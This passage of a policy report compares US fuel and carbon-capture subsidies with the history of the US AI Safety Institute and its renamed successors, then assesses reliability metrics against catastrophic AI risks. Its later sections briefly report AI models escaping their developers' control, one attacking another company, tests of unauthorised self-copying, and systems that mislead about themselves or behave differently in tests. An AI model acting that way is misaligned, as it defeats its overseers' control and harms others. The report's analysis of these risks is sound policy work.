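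The EPA (2026) announced the new volumes at a White House celebration of agriculture. In the announcement, it promised $3 billion to $4 billion in extra farm income, more than 100,000 jobs and less dependence on foreign oil, but did not mention greenhouse gases.

The law still required the EPA to analyse climate change, and the agency's rule estimates that the new volumes could raise emissions by 1 million tonnes a year, cut them by 17 million or cut them by 31 million. The EPA put a dollar value on fuel costs and energy security but not on emissions. Congress had listed climate change among many factors without giving any of them a weight, so the agency could raise the volumes without establishing that they would reduce emissions. An AI statute that listed catastrophic risk beside adoption and exports, with no duty attached to any of them, would likewise let officials expand a program without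 establishing that it reduced the risk.

### Whether corn ethanol reduces emissions

Conventional fuel, mainly corn ethanol, had met about 87 per cent of the mandate by the time Lark, Hendricks and colleagues studied its effects in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022). They compared American farmland between 2008 and 2016 with what they would have expected under the 2005 law alone, and attributed an extra 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year to the 2007 expansion.

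They used a model of crop markets to estimate that this demand had raised corn prices by about 31 per cent, with a plausible range of 5 to 70 per cent. They then used farmers' responses to past prices to estimate that the higher prices had added 2.1 million hectares of cropland. Some of this was newly ploughed land, which loses carbon from its soil. The rest was land that farmers would otherwise have returned to grass, where carbon would have built up again. The two effects together came to 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

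Spread over 30 years and divided by the energy in the extra ethanol, this is 29.7 grams per megajoule. Extra fertiliser, which releases nitrous oxide, adds 9, for a total of 38.7. In 2010 the EPA had put ethanol's emissions at 73.2 grams, after subtracting 3.8 for an expected reduction in emissions from American land. Replacing that reduction with the new estimate gives 73.2 + 3.8 + 38.7 = 115.7 grams, or 24 per cent more than gasoline's 93.1. Lark and colleagues cautioned that this was a partial revision and called for a full reanalysis.

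The Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, responded the same day with its *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022). It accused the researchers of stringing together worst-case assumptions and pointed out that the National Wildlife Federation had funded them.

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) criticised the study in more detail in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*. Most of them worked at universities or at Argonne National Laboratory, which maintains a rival model of ethanol's emissions. They checked images of two counties and concluded that many of the fields counted as new had lain idle for less than ten years, too short a time to store much carbon. They argued that the soil model suited undisturbed grassland and might overstate carbon losses on these fields by two to eight times. They also thought the study had counted fertiliser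 emissions twice, and that ethanol had grown partly for reasons unrelated to the 2007 law, such as oil prices.

The Department of Agriculture made a simpler check in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Much of the converted land had been in a federal program that pays farmers to keep fields under grass, usually for 10 to 15 years. The study implied that ploughing released about 73 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre. The grass would have had to absorb almost 5 tonnes an acre each year to store that much in 15 years, but the department's model assumes 0.4. The department supports farmers and helps to set the fuel volumes, so it is not neutral, but a gap this large is still a serious objection.

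Lark and colleagues had already answered several of these points in *Reply to Taheripour et al.* (2022). They had identified the converted land from a national survey and used satellite images only to work out its likely location and characteristics. Farmers had previously ploughed or grazed many of the grasslands underlying the soil model, and 36 per cent of the land in the federal program had stayed enrolled for at least two contracts. The EPA's model counts ordinary fertiliser use separately from changes caused by new cropland, so Lark and colleagues had not counted it twice. They defended their estimate of the law's effect, but added that the emissions from each extra gallon would be similar whatever had caused the growth.

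A second exchange was about prices. *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study* (Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues, 2022) found no correlation between corn prices and ethanol use from 2006 to 2021. In *Reply to Falconi et al.* (2022), Lark's team pointed out that a correlation cannot show what prices would have been without the mandate. The team added that its price and land estimates fell within the range of other studies, and that the main disagreement was over how much carbon each hectare loses. *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US* gives estimates from 0.5 to 0.95 million acres of new cropland per billion gallons, the highest of which is from Lark's team.

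The table gives ethanol's emissions relative to gasoline under three models, to show how much the answer depends on these choices. The last two rows are a rough calculation that applies the critics' corrections to Lark and colleagues' estimates.

| Assumption about American land | EPA, 2010 | California, 2019 | Argonne, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's original estimate | −21% | −24% | −42% |
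| Lark and colleagues' estimate | +24% | +12% | −3% |
| No extra fertiliser emissions, half the carbon loss | −1% | −13% | −29% |
| No extra fertiliser emissions, one-eighth of the carbon loss | −13% | −25% | −41% |

Corn ethanol fails the 20 per cent test that Congress set in 2007 under the EPA's 2010 model, even with the correction most favourable to it, but passes easily under Argonne's model with either correction. The evidence therefore neither proves that the program's main fuel is worse than gasoline nor establishes that it passes the test.

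### Paying for carbon that helps to extract oil

The carbon-capture credit, called 45Q after its section of the tax code, pays companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture and then bury or use. The owner of the capture equipment claims the credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45Q Tax Credit for Carbon Sequestration*. One use is to inject the gas into ageing oilfields to push out more crude. Companies later seal the wells, which traps the gas underground, according to S&P Global.

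Congress originally favoured burying the carbon without extracting oil. In 2008 it offered $20 for each tonne stored that way and $10 for each tonne used in an oilfield. The 2022 climate law set the rates at $85 and $60. For equipment that enters service after 4 July 2025, the 2025 budget law raised the oilfield rate to $85 as well, so storage without oil no longer earns more. (Clifford Chance law firm, *Enhanced Oil Recovery and Carbon Capture*, July 2025)

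The House had voted to leave the oilfield rate at $60. Volcovici reported for Reuters that the increase came from a proposal by John Barrasso, a Republican senator from Wyoming. The analytics firm Enverus estimated that the increase would lower a conventional project's break-even oil price from $28 to $16 a barrel (American Oil & Gas Reporter's *45Q Tax Credit Parity Significantly Improves CO2 EOR Economics* (2025)).

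The climate effect depends on how much of the extra oil adds to world consumption. Some of it only replaces other producers' oil, because extra supply lowers the price slightly and they then pump less. Suppose a factory captures one tonne of carbon dioxide that it would otherwise have released, and all of it stays underground. Suppose also that capturing and moving it causes 0.1 tonnes of emissions, and that injecting it brings up 2.5 barrels of oil, each of which causes 0.5 tonnes of emissions from extraction to burning. If a share *a* of the oil adds to world consumption, the net reduction is 1 − 0.1 − (2.5 × 0.5 × *a*), or 0.9 − 1.25*a* tonnes.

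| Use of the captured tonne | Share of oil that adds to consumption | Net reduction in tonnes | Credit paid per tonne of net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage without oil | None | 0.90 | $94 |
| Oil extraction | One-fifth | 0.65 | $131 |
| Oil extraction | One-half | 0.28 | $309 |
| Oil extraction | All | −0.35 | No reduction |

At the old rate of $60, the one-fifth case would have cost about $92 per tonne of net reduction, nearly the same as storage without oil. On these assumptions, the discount that the 2025 law removed had roughly matched the difference in climate benefit.

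The higher rate could still reduce emissions overall if it leads companies to capture carbon that they would otherwise have released. In the one-fifth case, each newly captured tonne cuts emissions by 0.65 tonnes, while each tonne diverted from storage to an oilfield raises them by 0.25. The higher rate therefore reduces emissions overall if more than about 28 per cent of the tonnes it brings to oilfields are newly captured.

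It may be hard to tell which of these is happening. GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026) identifies several obstacles to evaluating whether the credit works and warns that the risk of companies breaking the credit's rules could grow. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* proposed ending most of the agency's emissions reporting, including reports that tax officials use to check how much carbon companies have stored. The tax authority responded by letting companies rely on an independent engineer or geologist for 2025, according to Baker Botts' *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor*. In August 2026 it extended this arrangement and widened it to cover oil extraction (Obey, *IRS extends CCS credit safe harbor, as EPA targets GHG reporting rules*, 2026).

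### What the compromises built

Defenders of these programs can point to industries that might not otherwise exist. American capacity to make renewable diesel, which works in ordinary diesel engines, grew from about 280 million gallons a year in 2017 to about 5 billion at the end of 2025. Output of renewable jet fuel, often from the same plants, rose from at most 20 million gallons a year before 2024 to about 290 million in 2025. State programs and tax credits contributed to this growth along with the fuel standard.

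Advanced fuels have also partly recovered. Their 2026 requirement is 10.82 billion credits before adjustments for exempted refineries, according to an EPA (2026) fact sheet. That is nearly double the 2022 level but about half of what Congress had wanted by then. Most of the growth is in diesel made from vegetable oils and animal fats. The EPA acknowledges that when fuel producers outbid other users for these oils, those users may switch to palm oil or petroleum products, which could cancel some or all of the environmental benefit.

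The argument for 45Q is that oil revenue can pay for learning how to capture carbon. Imperial College London's *Extended 45Q Tax Credit in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill* contrasts this with Europe, where governments are developing storage without oil production. If oil projects make the equipment cheaper, a cement works could later use it and bury all its carbon. Oil companies' interest may also help explain why Congress increased the credit's value while cutting others.

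A compromised policy can do more good than a purer one if it lasts much longer. For example, a hypothetical program that delivers a third of the intended benefit every year for 20 years achieves more than three times as much as one that delivers all of it for two years. Australia's carbon price, which applied directly to emissions, lasted two years. But this reasoning works only if the compromised program does some good each year, and researchers dispute whether corn ethanol does. It also assumes that the alternative was a policy that would soon have ended, and nobody can observe what Congress would have passed instead.

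### Telling compromise from capture

One way to judge whether an industry has captured a program is to check whether the program pays more for larger reductions in the original risk. This is more informative than missed targets, such as the one for fuel from grasses and wood, which do not show capture by themselves. The fuel standard meets this test in part, since advanced fuels have their own quota, but ethanol from an exempt plant counts in full whatever its emissions. 45Q met it until 2025 by paying more for carbon dioxide that was stored without being used to produce oil. If supporters needed a concession to start an industry, they should be able to reduce it as the industry matures. Recent changes or plans in both programs have instead favoured domestic producers without requiring them to reduce emissions further.

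Another sign of capture is how officials respond to unwelcome evidence. In 2018 an official of Illinois Corn, a growers' group, wrote to the EPA on behalf of 19 signatories and asked it to adopt a newer analysis of corn ethanol's emissions, according to the EPA's reply. That is ordinary lobbying, and the newer analysis may have been better. The Renewable Fuels Association (2022) went further and asked the EPA to drop Lark and other researchers from a list of candidates for a peer review. Such requests show what the industry wants. There would be evidence of capture if the EPA regularly granted them, or if it stopped collecting data that could embarrass the industry.

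The clearest test of whether a program's defenders support its original purpose is whether they still support it when it conflicts with their own interests. Oil companies that wanted 45Q to reduce emissions would support strict checks on leaks, even if they might lose some of their credits. Likewise, companies that wanted an AI testing office to reduce catastrophic risk would defend its budget and also accept tests that could delay their own products. If they defend only the services that help them sell, the office may keep its funding while its work on catastrophic risk shrinks.

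## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute after "safety" was dropped

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change from Joe Biden to Donald Trump but has lost much of its public role. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that by November 2026 the office was on its third name, had no permanent director, had funding of $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Yet Republicans in Congress now praise it as good for American competitiveness, and in June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write it into law.

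### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration created the institute in 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognize it (Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute evaluate their main models, though it could not require them to.

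Soon after Trump returned to office in early 2025, the institute narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the team he set up to shrink the government, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The institute also had no part in the Paris summit that February.

In March, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. It told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The government chose this competitiveness language, whereas advocates of reframing usually imagine choosing it themselves.

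In May 2025, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that the office kept largely the same responsibilities in an early draft of the press release. In June, the administration instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

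The stated mission changed with the name, from "define and advance the science of AI safety" to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". But Lutnick's department told the center to keep testing commercial models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also gained the job of arguing against foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies.

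Close observers disagreed about what the change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson had a good reason to welcome the announcement, because he wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Carson's view better describes the center's testing, but Carvao was closer on its purpose.

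The office's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had nothing to do with safety or reliability. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on 29 September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, the kind many of them fear most.

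### A research consortium with a new name and a revived task group

In 2023 NIST also founded a consortium of more than 280 organisations to help develop ways of measuring AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST's founding notice, said these methods would "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a Federal Register notice. The new notice repeats most of that sentence and leaves the description of the research almost unchanged, but it omits "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", so the methods now "promote the development and use of AI".

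The consortium still plans to do some safety work. When NIST announced the new name, without the word "safety", it also listed six task groups. One drafts standards for checking whether an AI system is fit for its intended use, another develops tools for assessing risks, and a third works with IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, on problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. NIST also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which had evidently stopped at some point and which addresses one of the gravest risks in the field.

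The new terms also make it harder for members to defend the consortium in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives members a short approved statement about their participation and tells them to make no other public statements about the consortium. Members must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance before publication. These organisations know the work first-hand, so they would be natural defenders if a later government tried to close the consortium.

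### The tests continued and the reports stopped

The center kept working on national security risks through its first year under the new name. The German Marshall Fund noted that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to evaluate the most advanced models for these risks. The center also published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These reports suited the competitiveness argument because they warned businesses about real weaknesses and gave American companies a reason to avoid a foreign rival.

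Trump gave the leading role in testing to other agencies on 2 June 2026. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The commerce secretary must be consulted through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the center.

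A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did. The Journal expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

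There can be good reasons to keep such results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone else make one. But the center could publish whether a model had passed without giving those details, and the pause covered its public reports in general. Outsiders now have little way to judge how much biological and chemical testing the center still does, or whether anyone acts on the results.

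Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, used the competitiveness argument to call for the center to resume publishing. He wrote in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help American researchers and warn companies away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role but wanted the center to work alongside the agency. His letter is among the clearest examples of the reframing winning over a politician from the governing party. Congress was still asking about the missing reports in August, and the center was still not publishing in November.

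The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think being close to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

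### The same $10 million

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Prices rose in that time and AI models became far more capable, so the center now has to do more demanding work with the same money.

The 2026 spending agreement also gives the center less protection than its parent, NIST, because it sets a minimum for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for the center's share. The agreement's explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and, within that, "up to" $10 million for work through the center.

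For 2027, the administration has requested an extra $17 million for AI, part of it to expand the center, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The administration probably values the center, since it wants to expand this small office while cutting the institute around it. But even if the center received the whole $17 million, it would have $27 million a year, about a third of what its British counterpart has.

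The table follows the center's name, money, powers and work through the three periods.

| | 2024 | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Money per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Powers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, with the NSA deciding which models count as frontier models |
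| Work | Evaluating models and reducing AI risks in general | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, with public reports | Testing inside government, without public reports |

### The bill to write the center into law

The idea of writing the center into law came from a bipartisan House task force in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the task force, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

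The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Authorisation only permits the spending. The money arrives only if Congress also passes an appropriation, normally every year, and Congress could appropriate $10 million or nothing. Congress can also appropriate money without an authorisation, and it has funded the center for years without a law that establishes it.

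Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for the duties in his own bill. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Babin, the Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", and he warned the committee not to endanger the bill's later progress. The bill left the committee with $20 million.

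The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) uses the competitiveness argument throughout. It introduces the center under the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability". The center would measure risks to national and economic security, help agencies and outside organisations share information about those risks, and keep the United States ahead in AI research and evaluation. The commerce secretary would have to send Congress an annual assessment comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries.

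The draft would also require the director to set up voluntary agreements for testing models, including for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would also work on defences against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The draft does not name the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The director could still study that risk, because the draft allows evaluations of any relevant system, but would not be legally required to.

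This draft would have prevented little of what happened to the center in 2026. The director "may" publish evaluations, so the pause on reports would have been legal. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law, but the draft sets no deadline for filling later vacancies. The president could still have given the NSA the leading role in testing. The main gains would be that a president could no longer abolish the center without Congress, and that its director would join any interagency discussion of AI policy that the White House organises. The draft gives the director no power to regulate and lets the center hire at most 15 technical experts at special rates of pay.

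The committee approved the bill on 25 June, the latest step recorded in the American Institute of Physics's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). To become law, it would need to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature before this Congress ends in early January 2027. After that, its supporters would have to start again. A separate Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the center. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would codify the center and limit state AI laws.

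### Britain changed one word and kept more of the work

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, stressed national security and moved away from subjects that conservatives associate with the left.

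But the British institute kept working openly on loss of control, which had been one of its stated priorities when it opened in 2023. Two months after the renaming, it published tests of whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers without permission. That summer, it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

Money is one likely reason for the difference. The American center has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News, which implies that the British institute has about $80 million a year. With that budget, the British institute can add work on crime and keep its work on control, while the American center, with a few dozen staff at most, has to choose between them. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would raise the American budget to a quarter of the British one, and his withdrawn amendment would have raised it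 above the British one.

The British institute survived a change of government before it was renamed. A Conservative government founded it, and it kept "safety" in its name when Labour took office in July 2024. Labour renamed it seven months later. The institute's survival under its old name may have more to do with British politics than with names, because both main parties supported it and Labour had made no campaign promise to oppose "AI safety". The old name does no harm when the incoming government is friendly, but the reliability framing was meant for governments that are not.

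### Why the center survived 2025

The US government decided to keep the center sometime between Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and Lutnick's announcement in June, so whatever explains its survival must already have been true in those months.

The new framing let Lutnick present the center as a reversal of Biden's policy while keeping many of its tests, which would have been harder with an AI Safety Institute. But the name that Axios reported in May kept "safety" and added "leadership", which suggests that the administration chose to keep the office before it chose to drop the word. The competitiveness language may have mattered more than the removal of "safety", or it may only have been how officials described a decision they had made for other reasons.

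Companies had wanted a testing partner since the Biden years, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements. The Commerce Department described the renamed center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. Carson gave industry groups part of the credit for its survival. A company that has to discuss dangerous capabilities with the government would probably rather deal with one expert office than with several agencies. OpenAI defended the center again in June 2026, calling on the government to strengthen it. Officials ordered the pause on public reports soon afterwards, so OpenAI's support did not protect that part of the work.

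National security best explains which tests the center kept. Lutnick named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, dangers that defence and intelligence officials already work on. He did not name watermarking, which Kelly had stressed. But security officials can value the tests without valuing the center that runs them. When the administration became more worried in 2026, it gave the lead to the NSA and two other agencies and left the center out of the order.

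The center's small budget may also have protected it, as ENERGY STAR's probably did. Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST in 2026, including $10 million, or about 0.5%, for the center. Abolishing it would have saved almost nothing and annoyed companies and members of both parties.

Nobody can separate these causes by looking at one decision about one office. Security interest and low cost would probably have kept some form of AI testing in the Commerce Department under almost any name, and the new framing probably made the testing easier for Trump's officials to defend in public. A stronger case for the framing would need an example of a similar program that refused to change its language and closed.

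### What alarm changed in 2026

Alarm about particular AI models changed what politicians were willing to say and do in 2026, but it came too late to explain why the center survived in 2025. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and officials also worried about biological weapons. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick, who had dismissed earlier standards as a limit on innovators, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two of its newest models. The company disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

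The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore serious risks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* likewise describes an administration struggling to settle on a clear policy. Neither publication attributes the change to arguments about reliability. The capabilities of new models had frightened officials who had spent a year promising to leave the industry alone.

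In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. At a hearing that week, Obernolte said that the "loss of control at OpenAI" underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission". He told the committee that the center would probably need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can earn much more in private companies.

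Obernolte, a Republican, argued from the danger itself. He did not need to present loss of control to his colleagues as a threat to jobs or exports. This fits Dean Ball's view that Republicans might back a program focused on major risks, and the incident gave Obernolte a specific danger to point to. The reframing may still have helped him, since by then he was asking for money for an office with "innovation" in its name.

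Alarm can only partly explain the bill, because the proposal already had supporters in both parties. The task force had recommended codification in the previous Congress, the Senate bill dates from February 2026, and the House committee voted almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure. But the vote came after Mythos and the June order, and Babin presented the bill as support for the administration's work on cybersecurity, so alarm probably sped the bill up.

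The fears about Mythos also took work away from the center, because they led to the order that put the NSA in charge of classified testing and to the pause on public reports. In September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. It could have given that job to the center, whose staff already test the same companies' models.

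So far, alarm about AI has brought the center more spoken support than resources. In November its budget was still $10 million a year, although Trump's science adviser, the committee's chairman and the bill's sponsor had all called for more. The increase for 2027 could change that if Congress approves it, but it would still be unclear whether the center would spend the money on the dangers that frightened Congress or on promoting American AI, which is now also part of its mission.

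### The next change of party

The center has been through one change of party, from a Democratic president who founded it to a Republican who kept it. The next could come in January 2029 at the earliest. A Democratic president would then inherit an office that a Republican administration had renamed twice, told to oppose foreign regulation and brought closer to the White House. Some Democrats might want to restore its old mission, and others might see it as a lobbyist for technology companies. It is not yet known whether the competitiveness argument can protect a program when the party that did not adopt that argument takes power.

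The June draft of Obernolte's bill would expire five years after it became law. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would protect the center through the change of administration in 2029 but expire in December 2031, before the next one. Congress would have to renew it to keep that protection, and by then its members would know much more about what AI can do and what the center had done about it.

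The unanimous committee vote suggests that neither party wants to close the center now. It is weaker evidence of what a Democratic administration would ask the center to do, because the text the members agreed on lets whoever is in office decide on publication and much of what to test.

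## Which catastrophic risks reliability work covers and which it misses

A program devoted to reliability would do most to prevent accidents in critical systems and little to stop people from using AI to cause harm. Whether it would help against AI systems that pursue unintended goals depends on how broadly officials interpret "reliability". The strategy ultimately depends on the surviving program still reducing the original risk, which may therefore be true for some kinds of catastrophe but not others.

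### What makes a system reliable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to divide the reliability of AI agents into four parts:

- **Consistency:** the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when conditions change, for instance when a tool breaks or a user rewords a request.
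- **Predictability:** its stated confidence matches its results, so people know when to check its work.
- **Bounded harm:** its failures are rare and mild enough to accept, and people know roughly how often they happen.

A bus service is reliable in the same four ways if it takes the same time every day, runs in snow, reports delays accurately and has brakes that almost never fail. Industries set numerical limits for the most serious failures. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

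Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on research tasks and airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

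The researchers left harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 per cent could still have a good average. Their separate score for harm has a similar weakness. It is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits minor violations in 4 per cent of tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25) = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits severe violations in 1 per cent of tasks. Because severity is capped at 1, exposing a customer's data could also count as much as shutting down a power grid. The scale suits customer service, but a program concerned with catastrophes would need a different one.

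### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured consistency and robustness together. It gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On the strictest test, a model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each.

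The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict test. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict test.

If errors were random, a model with 98 per cent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 72 per cent of the time (0.98^16 ≈ 0.72). GPT-6.2 Astra was almost that accurate but got all 16 right 92.4 per cent of the time, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong on every try. Engineers can plan around consistent failures more easily than intermittent ones.

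These scores probably understate how reliable the models are in ordinary use, because the exam includes only questions that some model had got wrong. Individuals answered about 91 per cent of the original versions correctly, so the questions are harder for people than the exam's title suggests. The exam tests only whether answers are right, so a model could get a perfect score and still help someone plan an attack.

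### Matching reliability to four dangers

The table compares the four parts of reliability with four ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Gradual loss of control means people hand over decisions to AI systems until, in practice, they can no longer take them back.

| Danger | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Bounded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in critical systems | Fewer random errors | Fewer failures in unusual conditions | Staff know when to step in | Regulators can set limits, but very rare failures are hard to measure |
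| Deliberate misuse | Also helps attackers | Makes systems harder to hijack | Also helps attackers plan | Helps only if the limits cover harmful requests |
| Unintended goals | A system can pursue the wrong goal consistently | Helps if good behaviour carries over to new situations | Fails if the system's account of itself is misleading | Misleading if the system behaves differently in tests |
| Gradual loss of control | May lead people to stop checking | May lead people to stop checking | Helps people decide what to check | Can be used to justify less oversight |

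### Accidents in critical systems

Reliability work is most relevant to catastrophic risk when AI runs something many lives depend on. An AI system that helps control a power grid is less likely to cause a blackout if it handles a broken sensor and alerts an operator when it is unsure. Advocates can honestly describe this work as good for both safety and business.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal to the Pentagon, calls for testing AI models before the military buys them. The tests would check, among other things, whether a model identifies things correctly in satellite images, performs well under stress and resists manipulation. The paper argues that such tests would make rapid purchasing more reliable. They could also prevent a deadly mistake in combat.

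But fixing frequent failures does not necessarily prevent the worst ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most AI agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 failures cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. A team that studies 100 of them at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing the $1 billion failure. A company that wants satisfied customers has good reason to work on the other 999.

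Testing alone also cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers deal with this by working out how each part can fail and what would happen next. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, because researchers don't understand well enough how it works inside.

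Backup systems may help less in AI than they do in aircraft. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million. But Kelly and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. A power company that used one model to check another could therefore have much less protection than it would if their failures were independent. A public program could look for these shared weaknesses across companies, which no single company is well placed to do.

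### A dependable system also works for an attacker

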